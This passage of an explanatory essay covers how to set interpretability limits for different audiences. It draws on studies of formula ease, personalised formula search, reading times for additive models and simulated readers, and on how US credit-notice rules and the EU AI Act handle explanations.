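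ease = 79.1 − 0.2*s* − 0.5*o* − 3.4*a* − 4.5*k*

Here *s* is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, *o* is the number of operations, *a* is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic (such as square roots and cosines), and *k* is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another.

Adding a variable to a sum also adds a plus sign, so it lowers the ease by 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.9. Adding a cosine lowers it by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1, as much as four or five extra variables. If the cosine is applied to a square root, the ease falls by a further 4.5, for a total equal to nine or ten extra variables. A term budget that counted only variables would not reflect this difference.

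The equation accounted for about half of the variation in ease when the researchers tested it on answers they had held back. They did not fit separate equations for people with more and less mathematical experience, because they had too few respondents and their experience was unevenly spread. The method could produce an equation for each audience if enough people from each took part.

Virgolin and colleagues then had a program search for formulas to fit 13 datasets, once favouring formulas with high ease and once favouring short ones. Among the most accurate formulas it found, those chosen for ease had significantly lower errors on new data for nine of the 13 datasets. They were often slightly longer but used fewer cosines and similar operations. The researchers thought they were at least as easy to read as the shorter ones, but did not test this on readers.

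### Learning what each person prefers

The same team next tried to adapt the search to individuals in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021). Sixty-one engineering students took part in searches for formulas that predict house prices or credit approval. The program showed a student two formulas at a time, and the student clicked on the one that seemed more interpretable. A small neural network learned from the clicks and steered the search towards formulas that this student would prefer. To limit the number of clicks, the program chose pairs from the formulas for which the network's estimates were least certain. A run took about ten minutes.

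The researchers compared the networks by having each one rank about 9,000 formulas. On their scale, 0 means two rankings are identical and 1 is the average for a random order. On average, two students' rankings differed by 0.13, while a student's ranking differed from a ranking by length by 0.25. Most students' rankings were therefore closer to one another than to the ranking by length, although a few pairs of students differed widely.

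These results favour finding one good measure for a group over giving every member a personal limit. But some of the agreement came from the method, because each network was first fitted to the 2020 equation's ratings of 100 formulas. The students also had similar training, and the formulas used unexplained labels such as *x*₁ and *x*₂, so knowing about houses or credit gave no advantage. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how far domain experts and novices would differ.

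At the end, students compared formulas from their own session with equally accurate ones from searches that favoured short formulas. Among the more complex formulas, they preferred their own by a margin of about 20% for house prices, but preferred those from the other searches by about 7% for credit approval. With simpler formulas, the method made little difference. Personalised searches also gave slightly less accurate formulas on average, though the difference on new data was rarely significant. Virgolin and colleagues expect larger benefits with domain experts who know what the variables mean. A study with experts would also need to test understanding, because the students only said which formulas they found more interpretable.

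### Measuring how long people need

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) measured how long people needed to study an additive model. They divided each curve at its peaks and troughs into sections they called visual chunks, reasoning that readers tend to break up a line where it changes direction. For features with a straight-line effect, they could replace the separate graphs with bars in a single chart. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) also treat the number of peaks and troughs as a possible source of difficulty.

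In the first study, 305 people each studied one of 27 versions of a house-price model, with 4, 8 or 12 features. They knew that they would have to recall it afterwards. From the fitted reading times, a typical curve, with between three and four sections, slowed people down about as much as three bars. A straight line on a graph of its own counted for about one and a half bars. An audience that could manage 12 bars might therefore manage only about four curves. (The study's published weight for a bar, 0.686, appears to compare it with a straight-line graph and not with one section of a curve, so this comparison uses the reading times instead.)

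The study can't show whether a wavier curve takes longer to read. Most curves had a similar number of sections, so versions with more sections also had more curves. When Abdul and colleagues included both counts in their analysis, extra sections went with slightly shorter reading times. The contents of the display, together with people's age and how well they recalled it, explained only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. Differences between readers may explain much of the rest.

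Abdul and colleagues then developed a method that simplifies an additive model by smoothing some curves, turning others into bars and removing the least useful features. It produces many versions, so a designer can choose the most accurate one within a given reading load. In a second study with 398 people, they compared one version with a full additive model and a short list of weights. They conclude that their method can reduce the load without reducing accuracy, or increase accuracy without increasing the load.

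Only about a fifth of the 1,858 people who attempted the second study passed a chart-reading test and took part. A limit based on the results would suit people who read charts well, but it would probably be too high if a hospital applied it to all its patients.

The method does suggest how to set a separate limit for each audience. If every term lengthens the reading time by the same proportion, the time needed for *n* terms is

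*t* = *t*₀e^(*wn*)

where *t*₀ is the time a reader needs before the first term and *w* measures how much each term adds. If the hospital allows a total time *T*, the largest number of terms is

*n* = ln(*T* ÷ *t*₀) ÷ *w*

Suppose the hospital allows five minutes and both groups need two minutes for the instructions. If each term adds about 10% to the time for patients (*w* = 0.1) and 5% for specialists (*w* = 0.05), the limits are 9 and 18 terms. But specialists might have a higher limit only because they get through the instructions faster. If they needed one minute for the instructions and each term still added 10%, their limit would be 16. So a higher limit for specialists doesn't prove that they group the terms into chunks, and the hospital should estimate *t*₀ and *w* separately.

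Reading time is also a poor measure of understanding if people stop too early. Abdul and colleagues therefore had people draw the curves from memory, match unlabelled curves to features, and work out how changing one feature would affect the price. A hospital could set a minimum score on such tasks and count only the readers who reached it.

### Testing on simulated readers

Specialists are expensive to recruit, so a designer might first try out models on simulated readers. The program in *Rules or Weights?* simulates how people use weights or a decision tree to predict an AI model's decisions. It stores the features, weights and rules in a simulated memory, and selects a reasoning strategy by balancing the chance of being right against the time it takes. The researchers identified seven strategies by listening to 24 students think aloud, then compared the program's output with about 27,600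 decisions by 340 people.

People did best with weights when they predicted the quality of wine, where the features had roughly straight-line effects, and best with rules when they judged mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. They also found rules harder to recall than to read from the screen, and made less accurate predictions from memory. The simulated readers reproduced most of these results. A limit that works for a tree the reader can look at may therefore be too high for a tree that a doctor has to remember, and a list of weights may need a different limit from either.

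In *CoAX*, Rawshan and colleagues simulate readers who rely on memories of earlier cases. Each memory has a strength of −*λ* ln(*t*), where *t* is the time since the reader saw the case and *λ* is the rate of forgetting. The reader can no longer recall a case once its strength falls below a threshold *ρ*, after time e^(−*ρ*/*λ*). If *ρ* is −2 and *λ* is 0.5, the reader loses the case after about 55 units of time. Halving *λ* extends this to almost 3,000 units.

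In principle, a designer could adjust such settings until the program made the same mistakes as a small sample of patients or specialists, then add terms to the model until the simulated readers failed too often. But a small error in the estimated rate of forgetting could greatly change the limit. The human participants in these studies also saw only five or six features, so a limit of 20 terms would go far beyond the evidence.

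Neither program yet represents a domain expert. The researchers tried to keep prior knowledge out of both sets of experiments, and in one they replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". Slowing only the program's forgetting would simulate a person with a better memory in general, and the chess studies suggest that this is the wrong picture of an expert. To simulate a specialist, a designer would need to specify which terms the specialist sees as one chunk, and researchers can't yet measure that reliably.

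### Several views or several models?

Once a designer has a limit for each audience, she can build a separate model to fit each limit or build one model and show each audience a different part of it. Lalor and Guo use the second approach because both groups in their examples read about the same calculation at different levels of detail.

The choice affects whether readers learn the truth about a decision. Suppose the hospital keeps its nine-line score for doctors but gives patients a simpler model, in which the doctor comes if at least two of the four 2-point findings are present. A patient with only low blood pressure and high lactate meets that rule but has just 4 points, so the doctor doesn't come. Another patient has low blood pressure, fast breathing, little urine and high potassium. He has 5 points and sees the doctor, although the simpler model predicts he won't. The two models disagree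 on 71 of the 512 possible combinations of the nine findings, or about 14%. The share of real patients could be higher or lower, because some combinations are much rarer than others.

A view of the full score avoids this problem. The hospital can give each patient a list of his findings, with their points and the threshold, and everything on the list will be true of the model that made the decision. Sokol and Vogt similarly distinguish between explanations taken directly from a transparent model and explanations from a separate model built to imitate it. An explanation taken directly from the model is truthful even if another program extracts it afterwards, but one from an imitation may not match how the original model works.

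Truthful views can still mislead. Sokol and Vogt point out that a counterfactual explanation holds only for one person, and only if everything else about him stays the same. A patient who learns that normal lactate would have kept his total below 5 might wrongly conclude that lactate matters most for everyone. Also showing him a summary of the whole score would help, but it would give him more to read.

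Separate models make it harder to hold anyone responsible. A patient who complains about the simpler model may be objecting to a rule that did not affect his care, and an auditor who approves the doctors' model has not checked the patients' model. The hospital would also have to test and update both models whenever its patients or treatments changed. If it instead gives each audience a different view of one model, it can audit that model once, but it still has to check how each view selects what to show and pay to design and test a display for each audience.

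A separate model makes sense when people use it for a different decision. Someone deciding at home whether to call an ambulance can't measure lactate or creatinine, so they need a model that uses findings they can observe. The hospital should present this model as a guide to calling for help, not as an explanation of what its doctors do.

### Four reasons for an applicant

US credit law uses the approach with several views. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that discloses a credit score must list the key factors that lowered it, up to four. If the number of credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see someone's credit report) was a key factor, the company must list it even when it has already listed four others.

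Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks. Its official commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, though it sets no fixed number. This wording is long-standing, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B in November 2025, so the current text is worth checking.

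Neither rule limits the size of the model. A lender could use the two-layer credit model, give an applicant four reasons and let its analysts inspect all 23 features. The four reasons match Cowan's estimate of four chunks, but this doesn't show that lawmakers were thinking about working memory. For an applicant who doesn't know the terms, four reasons may also amount to more than four chunks.

Four reasons can also explain one refusal much better than another. In this invented example, two applicants each lost 120 points compared with a typical successful applicant, and each needs to recover 80 to get the loan.

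| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost on each of eight features | 40, 30, 20, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 15 on every feature |
| Points covered by the top four reasons | 100 | 60 |
| Would fixing all four be enough? | Yes | No |

The first applicant learns most of what he needs to know, but the second could correct everything on his list and be refused again. His four reasons are also an arbitrary choice, because all eight features counted against him equally. A lender could help by telling each applicant how much of the shortfall the listed reasons explain, which would add one number to the notice instead of four more reasons.

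The order of the reasons can also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare an applicant's points on each feature with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who barely passed. The applicant may fall furthest below these two averages on different features, so the same model can produce two different lists for the same person. An analyst who checks the notices therefore needs to know how the lender picks the reasons, as well as how the model works.

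Lalor and Guo suggest a stricter rule, under which regulators could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, calculated for people with a high-school education. This would limit the model itself, not just what the applicant sees. It might make lenders easier to hold to account, but it could force them to use less accurate models, and the score's faults would be written into law.

### What the EU requires

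The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between readers but sets no numerical limit for any of them. Its rules for high-risk systems cover systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The word "main" suggests that a bank may leave out less important factors, but the Act doesn't specify how many it must include. Lalor and Guo criticise the EU's older data protection law for the same omission, because it requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" without specifying how much detail is enough for different people.

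The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter from the duties on makers and deployers.

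Once these duties apply, Article 26 will also require deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could therefore train its analysts to read a large model and keep the short list of reasons for applicants, who have no such training.
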